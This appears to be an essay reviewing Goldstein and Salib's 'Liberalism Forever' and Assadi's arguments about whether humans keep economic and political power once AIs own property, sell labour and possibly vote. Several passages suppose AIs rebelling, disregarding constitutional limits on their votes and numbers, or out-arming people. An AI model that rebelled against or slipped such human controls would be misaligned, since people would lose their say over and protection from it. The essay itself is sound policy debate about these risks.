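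Assadi expects AIs to own most property in the end, whatever people do. If political power follows wealth, people might keep their income but lose any say over taxes, land use or property law. Salib and Goldstein leave open whether AIs should vote. They note that foreign companies often own property securely without being able to vote, because governments would lose business by taxing them too heavily. People could also end up owning property without political power, but a country that gained nothing from these people would have less reason for restraint.

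Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that markets and democracy can prevent this. If AI replaces most workers, most voters will want the government to tax AI and share out the money. People will then remain the economy's main customers, so companies will keep making what people want. Politicians will also have to keep pleasing voters, because a leader who needs more than half the votes can win them most cheaply with policies that help nearly everyone.

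They also reject the idea that a government living on AI taxes would neglect its citizens, as oil states can. Such states usually own the oil and sell it abroad. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or stop production.

This is a good reply as long as people own the AI. But Goldstein and Salib also consider a future in which billions of AIs own themselves and sell their labour, and the property rights the two have proposed elsewhere would make that future more likely. The government would then depend on the AIs' cooperation, and people could withhold only their votes.

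Voters' power to tax AI also conflicts with Assadi's case for secure property. Goldstein and Salib suggest that if one company owned all the AI labour, voters could easily take its wealth and share it out, but Assadi thinks such a seizure frightens every other owner. If people vote to take most of what AIs earn, AIs will have less to lose by rebelling. But people's votes won't give them much influence if they never vote for anything that AIs strongly oppose. A moderate tax might satisfy both sides, but people would have to keep it moderate even when most of them wanted more.

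Goldstein and Salib recognise that votes could be diluted, because anyone with enough computing power could create millions of AIs that share their politics. Their paper suggests denying the vote to AIs that serve a particular person, capping the share of votes that AIs can cast, or limiting how fast AIs can multiply, and writing such rules into the constitution.

It is less clear why powerful AIs would keep obeying those rules. The paper draws on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites share power because they fear revolt. Elites can break a promise of higher spending once the danger passes, but they find it much harder to take back the vote. If revolt became impossible, they would lose this reason to share power. Goldstein and Salib reply that cheap new weapons might keep ordinary citizens dangerous, and that poor AIs might also demand a share of the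 wealth. Neither reply is very reassuring for people, because AIs could probably use new weapons better than people could, and a government that feared poor AIs would have a reason to pay the AIs rather than people.
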